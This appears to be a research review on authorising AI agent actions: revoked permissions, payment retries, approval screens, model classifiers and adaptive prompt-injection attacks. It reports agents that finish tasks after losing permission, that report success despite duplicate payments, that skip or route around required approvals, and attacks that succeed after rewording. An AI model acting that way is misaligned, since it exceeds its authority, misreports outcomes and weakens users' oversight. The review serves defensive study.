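Ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect that an agent completed a task without authority. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from tau-bench, a standard test of tool-using agents, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks, and the official scorer gave all of these runs full credit. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so it does not check whether the agent was still allowed to make the change. When the agents could see the revocation, they did not make the change.

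### Continuing after a refusal

A refusal needn't end the task. When the sink enforced the policy in the 18 service tasks, each model had 42 runs in which an authorised way to finish remained, such as renewing an outdated premise. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of those runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable 5 found it in all 29 runs that its provider did not refuse.

Results were more encouraging on coding tasks. Agents running on OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, fixed a bug and published the fix to a production server. Without a check on the grant, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 runs after the experiment revoked their permission. With the check, the sink blocked the release, and the agents moved to a separately approved staging server in 11 of 12 runs. The instructions had named that alternative, so the test shows only that the agents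 could follow a fallback plan they were given.

In all 12 unauthorised publications, the code passed its tests. In the protected runs without a notice, no agent checked its permission before first trying to publish.

### When nobody knows whether the payment happened

Suppose the sink accepts a valid payment, but the connection times out before the agent receives the reply. The agent can't determine from the timeout whether the payment went through. Sending it again may pay the supplier twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

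Checking whether an action has already happened before retrying it can prevent duplicates, but it is unreliable while the original request is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services that lost or delayed replies. When the action had happened and only the reply was missing, the strongest models checked the record before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they found no record of the action, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

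Better reasoning can't solve the delayed case, as Li proves. Imagine one situation in which the request never arrives and another in which it arrives after a delay *δ*. Until then, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both. If it would finish the task within time *T* in the first situation, it must have sent the payment again by then. It therefore does the same in the second, and pays twice whenever

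*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

where *λ* is the time a completed payment takes to appear in the bank's list.

Services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. The service performs each labelled request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li gave every write a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it when they retried.

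A key doesn't help if the agent gives up on the first request and obtains a new approval with a new key, because the bank then handles the two requests as unrelated payments. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats a retry as a question of authority. It sets aside one use of the user's approval before sending anything and still counts it as used if the reply is lost, like the shared record that Zhou and Zhang proposed for helper agents. It also rechecks the exact request and the provider's current state as the effect happens.

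AID-Guard first asks the bank what happened to the request. If the payment went through, the matter is closed. If the bank has no record of it, AID-Guard doesn't conclude that the payment failed, because the request may still be travelling. It needs the bank to cancel that request permanently, so that a late arrival has no effect, and to confirm the cancellation. Only then can it return the unused approval or issue one replacement. For a reserved use *r* with resulting effects *E*(*r*), the protocol guarantees

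|*E*(*r*)| ≤ 1,

counting the original and any replacement together. If a provider can't cancel a request in this way, AID-Guard leaves the outcome as unknown and sends nothing further.

### How AID-Guard performed

Tong and colleagues tested the protocol against Stripe, a payment company, using its test mode. All 210 trials ended as predicted. In 30 others, they cancelled a payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected it when it was submitted late, and completed one replacement. In another 30, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time, and in ten they simulated a crash during recovery. Ten trials with Resend, an email service, followed the same cancel-and-replace sequence. None of these produced a duplicate. However, these were a limited number of tests of particular sequences, and Resend stores its keys for only 24 hours.

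When Tong and colleagues removed AID-Guard's single-use rule or its block on late delivery, no extra effects occurred, because the test provider's own safeguards prevented them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much protection those two parts add.

In a separate security test on AgentDojo, an attacker controlled everything the agent proposed. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions. But the approved actions came from the benchmark's reference answers, so the test assumes somebody has already written a correct contract.

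Under that strict contract, the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 41 to 20 of 48 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max, drops of 44 and 35 percentage points. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose arguments didn't match the reference exactly. In a later run, the models completed 22 and 26 tasks under a looser contract that allowed some variation and up to three uses, compared with 12 and 17 in a fresh run of the strict one. None of the 864 attack runs in that experiment caused harm.

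AID-Guard is also much slower than CommitGate. A typical successful run took 6.85 seconds, 2.35 times as long as the unprotected version. Recovery took 10.0 seconds on average after a lost reply, and 14.5 seconds when AID-Guard had to establish that nothing had happened. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to repeated checks and writes to disk in an unoptimised prototype.

### What the guarantees assume

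Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs of commit-time authorisation show that every effect has a valid justification when the sink applies it, provided that the services issuing the claims are honest, the policy is complete and no effect bypasses the sink.

False claims can come from ordinary mistakes as well as fraud. If the approval service attaches version 8 to an approval that someone gave for version 7, the coherence check accepts it, because the false claim names the right justification. When Santos-Grueiro made a component falsely report that outdated facts were current, CommitGate's first check passed on all three test systems.

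A complete policy is hard to write because an approval often depends on things the approver never saw. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied this problem in 20 public software projects, where approving one deployment file also allows the deployment to use other files. Of 542 recorded changes to a file that such a deployment reads, 296 left the approved file untouched, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. Covering all the relevant files would require a new approval after about one change in ten.

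Agents can't reliably supply the list. Two coding agents listed every relevant file in 59 of Hossen's 62 runs, but they gave up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two of the incomplete lists left out all the files that described what the deployment would create.

Shu's results show that a check can miss attacks when it omits relevant facts. The mechanism stopped all 4,403 invalid actions in Shu's own test but let through 25% of 2,560 attacks from another team's suite, which included facts the mechanism didn't represent. Including every available fact can block harmless actions. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to counters for a whole service, the sink rejected all nine harmless actions in one test because something unrelated had changed.

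Whether anything can bypass the sink depends largely on who holds the credentials. In *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), as in SUDP, only the component that checks the approval can use the credential for the final action. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could skip the check and act directly. AID-Guard also depends on who holds the credentials. Tong and colleagues checked all 39 entries in their list of possible routes and credentials, but their software doesn't look for routes missing from the list.

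In the invoice task, the agent would have to give up its ordinary logged-in session at the bank, which accepts payments without a reservation.

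## Asking a person to authorise an action again

When the bank's check finds no current approval for a payment, the agent can stop, look for another authorised way to finish, or ask the user for a new approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products it examined ask for approval while the agent works. Every later check relies on the user's answer, so a careless approval can let a fraudulent payment pass the bank's check.

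A designer has to decide when the agent should ask for authorisation again, what the user sees, and which actions the answer covers. These decisions can go wrong independently. An agent may fail to ask when it should, even if its request would have been clear, and a user who understands a request for one payment may click a button that permits all future payments.

### What triggers a request

The simplest trigger for asking is the agent's own judgement that a step is sensitive or unclear. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of 203 surveyed developers wanted coding agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, which would be hard to detect with a fixed rule. But a hostile email can influence the same model that decides whether to ask. In Microsoft's tests, an agent stated that it would need confirmation, then filled in a web form anyway. Requests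 from the model are therefore useful signals but not a boundary, because nothing stops the action when the model fails to ask.

A fixed trigger works outside the model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox and must request approval for any action that crosses the sandbox's boundary. The invoice contract's requirement for a fresh decision before any term changes is also a fixed trigger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for a permanent "approval floor", a set of irreversible or far-reaching actions that need a person's authorisation however reliable the agent becomes. Fixed triggers are predictable, but they interrupt harmless actions that meet their conditions and miss harmful ones that don't.

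Users can't always tell whether a fixed trigger or a model decides when an agent asks for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser console showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model was apparently deciding when the setting applied, even though the setting looked like a fixed trigger. The researchers found no way to prevent this except by cutting off the tool.

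A click on "Approve" doesn't prove that the user made it, because a computer-use agent can click buttons too. Fresh authentication makes the user prove that they are present at that moment, for example with a security key on a device the agent can't operate. SUDP uses such a key to sign the exact operation, but the signature doesn't show that the user read the request. People who had to touch a key 40 times a day would probably learn to do it without reading the request.

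### How carefully people answer

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges got a closer look from 76.6%. Nearly 59% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would rule out the invoice task.

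The participants were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media. They also reported their own habits, so they may have understated how careless they were.

Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. That difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. This survey also relied on self-reports and can't show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to expect that more warnings would make people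 review actions closely.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, approved four of the seven kinds of action more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing these requests with an automated reviewer.

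The people in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action did much better than Anthropic's testers, but more than a third of the requests they reviewed were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. Harmful requests are also rare in normal use, so Anthropic's figure is probably the more realistic guide to what happens late in a working day.

### Showing what an action would complete

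Even an attentive user may lack the facts to judge a request, as with Codex's prompts in the YoloFS tests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. A note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request breaks the user's restriction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

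Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. To reveal cumulative violations, their software records which data went into each file. Write *L*(*z*) for the recorded ancestry of file *z*. If the agent writes *z′* after reading *z₁* to *z_k*, then

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z_k*).

The software counts every input as a possible source, even if the agent copied nothing from it. This avoids losing track of sensitive data but can cause false alarms.

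The Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) is an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the software's own records. A single statement above the buttons gives the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps. For `report.csv`, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the events behind the statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

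In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers from social media each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. That gave 960 decisions, 240 for each interface.

| Interface | Information shown | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The action's full details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
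| Full log | Those details, the user's restriction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Only the comparison between the last two rows tests whether organising them helps, and its result is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with CCL than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. CCL users decided about five seconds faster. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where the design should have helped most, each group approved seven of 30.

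The experiment is exploratory because it had 20 people per interface and no preregistered analysis plan. Half the requests were harmful, which gave participants an unusual reason to be suspicious, but those using the best interface still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

In a separate test without participants, the software that supplies CCL's statements flagged 107 of 120 violations. A user would see no correct statement about the 13 it missed. Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions whenever it found a violation or lacked evidence. Harmful effects fell from 52 to six of 120 attack runs with one small model, and from 58 to seven with another, but four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks succeeded with each. The scenarios differed from those in the user experiment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but blocking clear violations looks more reliable than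 displaying them well. Hossain and colleagues suggest reserving the user's attention for cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide.

### How far an answer extends

A user can approve one action, a plan, a session or a standing rule. Broader approvals mean fewer interruptions, but they cover more actions the user hasn't considered.

| The user approves | What this could cover in the invoice task | Main weakness |
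|---|---|---|
| One action | $480 to the supplier's account, once | So many requests that users stop reading |
| A plan | Finding the invoice, paying it and saving the receipt | New information may make the plan wrong |
| A session | Any payment until the session ends | Other payees and amounts, unless software limits them |
| A standing rule | Payments in all later sessions | The rule outlasts the reason for it |

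According to Wang, Li and Tian, a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. People seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must exist because most commands are routine, and some may exist because developers reject safe plans that are a poor way to write the program. Approving a plan gives little protection unless software makes the agent follow it, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

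Session permissions can be hard to withdraw. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it.

Standing rules tend to be very broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

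Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research. Twelve tried to reduce the effort of setting permissions, 11 defined permissions formally, and 12 enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but no system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents were generally better at letting users change or revoke permissions.

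Some proposals use a person's past answers to predict future ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so the system would learn to approve whatever the person approves when tired or rushed. They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. A user who refuses a payment may object to the amount, or may not want the agent to pay the bill at all, so the screen should offer both answers.

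### Standing rules with limits

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers users standing rules narrower than a whole tool. It describes each tool call by the scope of its input, the destination of its output, the sensitivity of the data and the effects of the action. Write *φ* for the description of a new call and *φ′* for a boundary the user has already approved. The call goes ahead without a request if

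*φ* ⊑ *φ′*,

meaning that it is no broader than the approved boundary in any of these respects. If the call is broader, ConLeash asks the user and offers a choice of new boundaries. For example, a user might let the agent search only the current file or the whole sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash asks again. Users can also state prohibitions that no approval overrides.

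Fixed logic decides whether to ask the person again, but it relies on descriptions written by a model, so a wrong description can lead to a missed or unnecessary request. The rule language also can't express time limits, so other software would have to enforce the invoice contract's 18:00 deadline.

Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn tested ConLeash. Before the test, 13 reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. Each person then did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons for allowing or denying a tool. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, where it applied only within a boundary, and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, where it covered the whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

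The 13.3% is surprisingly low, given that most participants admitted to using the button to get rid of prompts. They may have behaved better because researchers were recording their choices. The study shows that people will accept narrower rules when software offers them, but it mainly measured their choices and how they rated the interface, so it doesn't show that they refused harmful actions more often.

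Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. The sessions contained 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved, for instance by deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash detected 278 of these calls. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, stopped six, and "Always Allow" stopped none. The comparison uses ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

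### Letting a model answer instead

Auto mode has largely replaced the approval requests that Claude Code used to show. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. Auto mode also keeps a user's narrow standing rules but suspends those broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. A classifier model decides whether to block the remaining actions. Its quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

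The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page couldn't reach it, and removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't influence its decision. But this also removes facts the classifier may need. In the invoice task, its input would include the user's request for a payment to the account on file and the account number the agent is paying. It wouldn't include the bank's list of payees, so the classifier couldn't determine whether the two accounts matched. A fixed rule with access to that list could check this immediately.

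According to the first error rates that Anthropic published, in March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Most of the security advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined involved the same scope error.

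*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 prompts that deliberately left an action's scope or risk unclear. Yan notes that the automated systems tested missed some actions that exceeded their authorisation.

Anthropic's more recent figures are better, though they come from different tests. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and it did no worse in longer sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

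In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off. Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

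*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that decides on actions at the sandbox boundary in the user's place. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the boundary does not change. A reviewer can also judge a command's effects as well as its wording. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the reviewing model receives a report of what a command did, including changes that would take effect later, and the software keeps the results only if the model approves.

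Whether a model reviewer makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. Let *R* be the actions that fixed rules allow outright, *Q* the actions they refer to a reviewer, and *M* the actions the model would approve. When the model answers in place of a person, the agent can perform

*R* ∪ (*Q* ∩ *M*).

Each miss then permits something that no fixed rule had allowed. That may still be an improvement if the alternative is a person who approves 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users do. When the model only screens what the rules already allow, the agent can perform

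*R* ∩ *M*,

and a miss costs nothing compared with having the rules alone. Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT use a model to tighten permissions in this way, when it refused to send an email that looked like a prompt injection even though they had asked for it.

A model is more flexible than a fixed rule but less predictable. It can assess commands that nobody listed in advance, and it can distinguish a harmless deletion in a test folder from a disastrous one in a live database. But a rule that permits payments only to the supplier's saved account works the same way every time, however persuasive an email is, and an auditor can read it. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside. These work only if the classifier detects the action, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems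 themselves.

### An approval screen for the invoice task

The delegation contract already permits the agent to pay $480 to the supplier's saved account, so the user doesn't need to authorise that payment again. The authorisation screen should appear only when the agent asks to change a term of the contract, because users are more likely to read a screen they rarely see. For example, it should appear if the agent reads a message with new bank details for the supplier and asks to pay the new account.

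```
THE AGENT WANTS TO CHANGE WHO GETS PAID

You asked:     "Find the supplier's invoice, pay up to $500 to
               the account on file, and save the receipt."
Saved account: ending 4417
New account:   ending 9052 - you have never paid this account
Amount:        $480, once
Source:        the new number came from an email    [open it]
Not checked:   whether the supplier sent that email
If you pay:    the bank may not be able to recover the money

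[ Don't pay this account ]     [ Stop the whole task ]
[ Pay it once - confirm with your security key ]
```

The contract software triggers the request, so the agent can't skip it. The bank supplies the account numbers, and a record of what the agent read shows where the new number came from. None of the text comes from the agent's summary, which the email could have influenced. The screen shows a warning that the payment may be irreversible, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, and has separate options for refusing the payment and stopping the task. An approval covers one payment of $480 to that account and expires after a few minutes.

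| Error | Would the design catch it? |
|---|---|
| An email supplies a fraudster's account | Yes, unless the user believes the email and approves |
| The list of payees moves and the agent selects the wrong one | Yes, because the payee no longer matches the contract |
| The amount due rises to $840 | Yes, because it exceeds the limit |
| The agent presses the approval button itself | Yes, because it can't use the security key |
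| The agent pays an old $450 invoice that the user settled by cheque | No, because the payment fits the contract and no screen appears |
| A forged invoice overstates what the user owes the real supplier | No, if the total is $500 or less |
| The agent types the account details into a shared document | No, because the screen covers only changes to the contract's terms |

If a relevant fact changes after the user approves, the sink has to catch it.

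The first row is the weakest of the successes, because participants using CCL approved almost a quarter of harmful requests and a user who expects a bill from this supplier has good reason to believe the email. A stricter design would remove the third button. The user would have to add the new account on the bank's own website, ideally after phoning the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email, and then restart the task. This would slightly delay payment to a supplier that really had changed banks.

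Catching the invoice already paid by cheque would require a screen before every payment that asks whether the user has paid the bill some other way. After a few dozen ordinary invoices, most users would probably click through it.

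## Whether these principles are more than patches

A developer could add a screen that asks whether the user has already paid a bill by cheque, then another screen for the next mistake someone reports. Each screen would be a patch, because it fixes one known fault and leaves similar ones in place. Jones and colleagues offer their principles as an alternative to patching, but delegation contracts, execution boundaries and runtime reauthorisation could turn out to be one more layer of patches. Four tests help to tell the difference:

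- coverage: whether the measure stops a class of failures, including ones nobody has reported yet;
- unseen attacks: whether it holds against an attacker who knows how it works and keeps trying;
- change of model: whether it works as well after the vendor replaces the model;
- checkable assumptions: whether someone can find out, before relying on it, that the conditions it needs are true.

### Where each principle passes and fails

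The table applies these tests to two conventional remedies and to the separate parts of each principle.

| Measure | Covers a class of failures | Holds against unseen attacks | Survives a new model | Assumptions can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix for one reported bug | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Training a model to resist injection | Yes | Not reliably | No | No |
| Contract terms enforced by software | Yes, for effects the terms describe | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
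| Contract terms written by a model | Yes | Only if the model reads no hostile text | No | Partly, by reading the terms |
| A boundary in front of the sink | Yes | Yes, on the routes it covers | Yes | Partly, because unlisted routes stay hidden |
| Reauthorisation by software at the sink | Yes | Yes, if the facts it receives are true | Yes | Mostly |
| Reauthorisation by a person | Yes | No | Yes | No |
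| Reauthorisation by a model | Yes | Not reliably | No | No |

The invoice contract blocks a payment to an unlisted account whether a fraudulent email, a misread screen or a software bug led the agent to request it. This doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was or which model read it. But when a model writes the contract's terms, their quality depends on the model, as Progent's uneven results suggest.

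Reauthorisation divides in the same way, depending on who or what makes the decision. A check at the sink uses fixed rules to compare signed facts. A person may approve an action without reading the request, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they let a dangerous command through. Nobody can predict which users will read which screens. If a model makes the decision, the check is a learned defence and has the same weaknesses as training a model to resist injection.

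Each principle works well where it follows fixed rules, but where it needs judgement it does little better than the defences it was meant to replace.

### The same faults in different products

These faults recur across different systems, which suggests that careless programming is not the cause. Jones and colleagues reproduced the faults they studied on deployments with different tools and models. All ten agents that Jiang and colleagues tested acted on outdated screens. The 17 security advisories on lost or exceeded approvals cover three separate products.

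More cases followed in July 2026, when four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). A team at Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting certain tasks but didn't check that the click came from the user. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction would presumably have started the task, because the fault was in the software around it.

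This is decent evidence of a shared cause, but the products are less independent than they look because they copy one another's interfaces and many run on the same few models. Most of the 17 advisories also concern a single product. Even if the cause is shared, that doesn't prove that a particular remedy works.

### Attackers who adapt

Evidence against learned defences is stronger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). They tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of them.

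Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found that coding agents remain vulnerable. Their attacker controls one component of a shared software project, such as a test service, but has no authority over another developer's machine. Ten attacks used up resources, exposed information or changed the state of the project on that machine. They succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials with five models in a simple research agent. Attacks succeeded less often on commercial products, at 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products suppressed several attacks in their original form, but some of those worked after rewording.

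The effect of the same text also varied widely depending on where in the workflow the agent read it. GPT-5.4-mini took the harmful action in 8.9% of trials when the text appeared in one part and 93.3% when it appeared in another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was 2.2% to 97.8%. A good score on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves elsewhere. These models are no longer current, but newer ones could easily vary in the same way.

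Fu and colleagues tried adding defences to the prompt. General warnings did little. Explicit rules about forbidden operations stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. The researchers suggest tracking which component produced each piece of feedback and checking sensitive actions as they run, which amounts to an execution boundary, but they don't build one.

Developers have also changed how they test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find attacks, partly because the company's latest models had reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. Once models reach the top of a test, their scores can't show whether they resist injection in general or only the injections in that test.

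Few structural defences have faced an adaptive attacker either. The attacks on COBRA couldn't respond to its plan, and nobody attacked Secure-CUA. The tests of CELLMATE and AID-Guard are the most convincing, because the attacker controlled the agent from the start and so had nothing to gain from clever wording. Both systems blocked every attack, but the tests were small and none of the attacks searched for a route that the designers had overlooked.

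### Guarantees that depend on the deployment

The proofs about execution boundaries rely on assumptions that often don't hold in real deployments. For example, an agent that runs with its user's own credentials can bypass the boundary check, so the proof, though still correct, doesn't apply.

A stated assumption gives engineers something to test. They can try to reach the bank from inside the agent's container without going through the proxy, and see whether the connection opens. Manifold's researchers did something similar when they checked whether Claude for Chrome could distinguish a real click from a forged one. No comparable test can establish that a model will resist wording it has not encountered.

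The answer works better for some assumptions than others. Engineers can test a network rule in minutes, but to confirm that a description of a bank's website includes every field that matters, they need knowledge that perhaps only the bank has.

### Harm within a valid grant

An agent can also do damage without breaking any rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The payment rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewal commits the company to a new contract that nobody asked the agent to make. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because a renewal doesn't match its rules for invoices.

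OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. That works if somebody has distinguished renewals from invoices in advance.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain why no contract can close this gap completely. An action either follows the rules or doesn't, and software can check this afterwards, for example by confirming that a payment stayed under $500. But there is no formal definition of whether the action was what the user wanted, and no later observation settles it. User feedback is a poor substitute because people often accept results they didn't intend.

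Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It cryptographically fixes a purchase's amount, merchant and time window, and carries the user's looser instructions without claiming to enforce them. They consider the engineering sound but think the name could lead auditors and users to believe that software has verified something it can't. They recommend reporting two results, a pass or fail for the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action fits the user's intent. The agent would need a higher estimate to proceed with actions that are harder to reverse. They admit that nobody knows how to calibrate the estimate, since the user's actual intent is in the user's head.

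Even so, a contract can limit the size of a mistake it can't prevent. OpenAI's guide has a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Under the invoice contract, that is one $500 payment to the supplier, whereas in an ordinary logged-in session it could be the account's whole balance.

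### Lost work and loosened controls

Zhong and colleagues found reports of users turning off sandboxes that blocked their test suites, and OpenAI's guide warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". AID-Guard's strict contract more than halved the number of tasks one model completed. A company that measures its agents by completed work will feel pressure to loosen such a contract's terms, perhaps until they allow the fraud they were written to prevent.

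Losses on this scale aren't inevitable. Secure-CUA completed almost as many website tasks as the unprotected agent, though it took about three times as long. Prompt-level defences cause similar losses, as the refusals in the tests by Fu and colleagues show, so giving up structural controls doesn't avoid the problem.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes a disciplined way to loosen controls. Software reviews the logs of past runs for permissions that tasks never use and for refusals that coincide with failed work. It recommends changes to a policy owner, and approved changes apply only to future tasks. Silverlock cautions that repeated refusals are weak evidence on their own, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. An unused permission may also be needed in a rare emergency.

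### Old ideas in a new setting

Least privilege and complete mediation date from 1975, and Hardy recommended capabilities in 1988. If these ideas were going to solve the problem, one might expect them to have done so by now.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, accepts that the principles are old but argues that existing software applies them to the wrong unit. A typical policy engine evaluates one request from one user, so it can miss a harmful combination of permitted steps. It may also identify only the last agent in a chain and lose the record of who delegated what. Most engines can only allow or deny a request.

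In Tallam's design, a "reasoning plane" checks each step the agent takes against the full chain of delegation and what has happened so far in the session. Four other planes, covering the network, identity, devices and data, carry out its decisions with the company's existing tools. The reasoning plane can refuse or pause an action, refer it to a person, postpone it until a condition holds, change the request, narrow the agent's authority, or reverse an effect. Despite its name, it applies explicit policy, so an injected instruction fails if it needs authority that the delegation chain doesn't confer.

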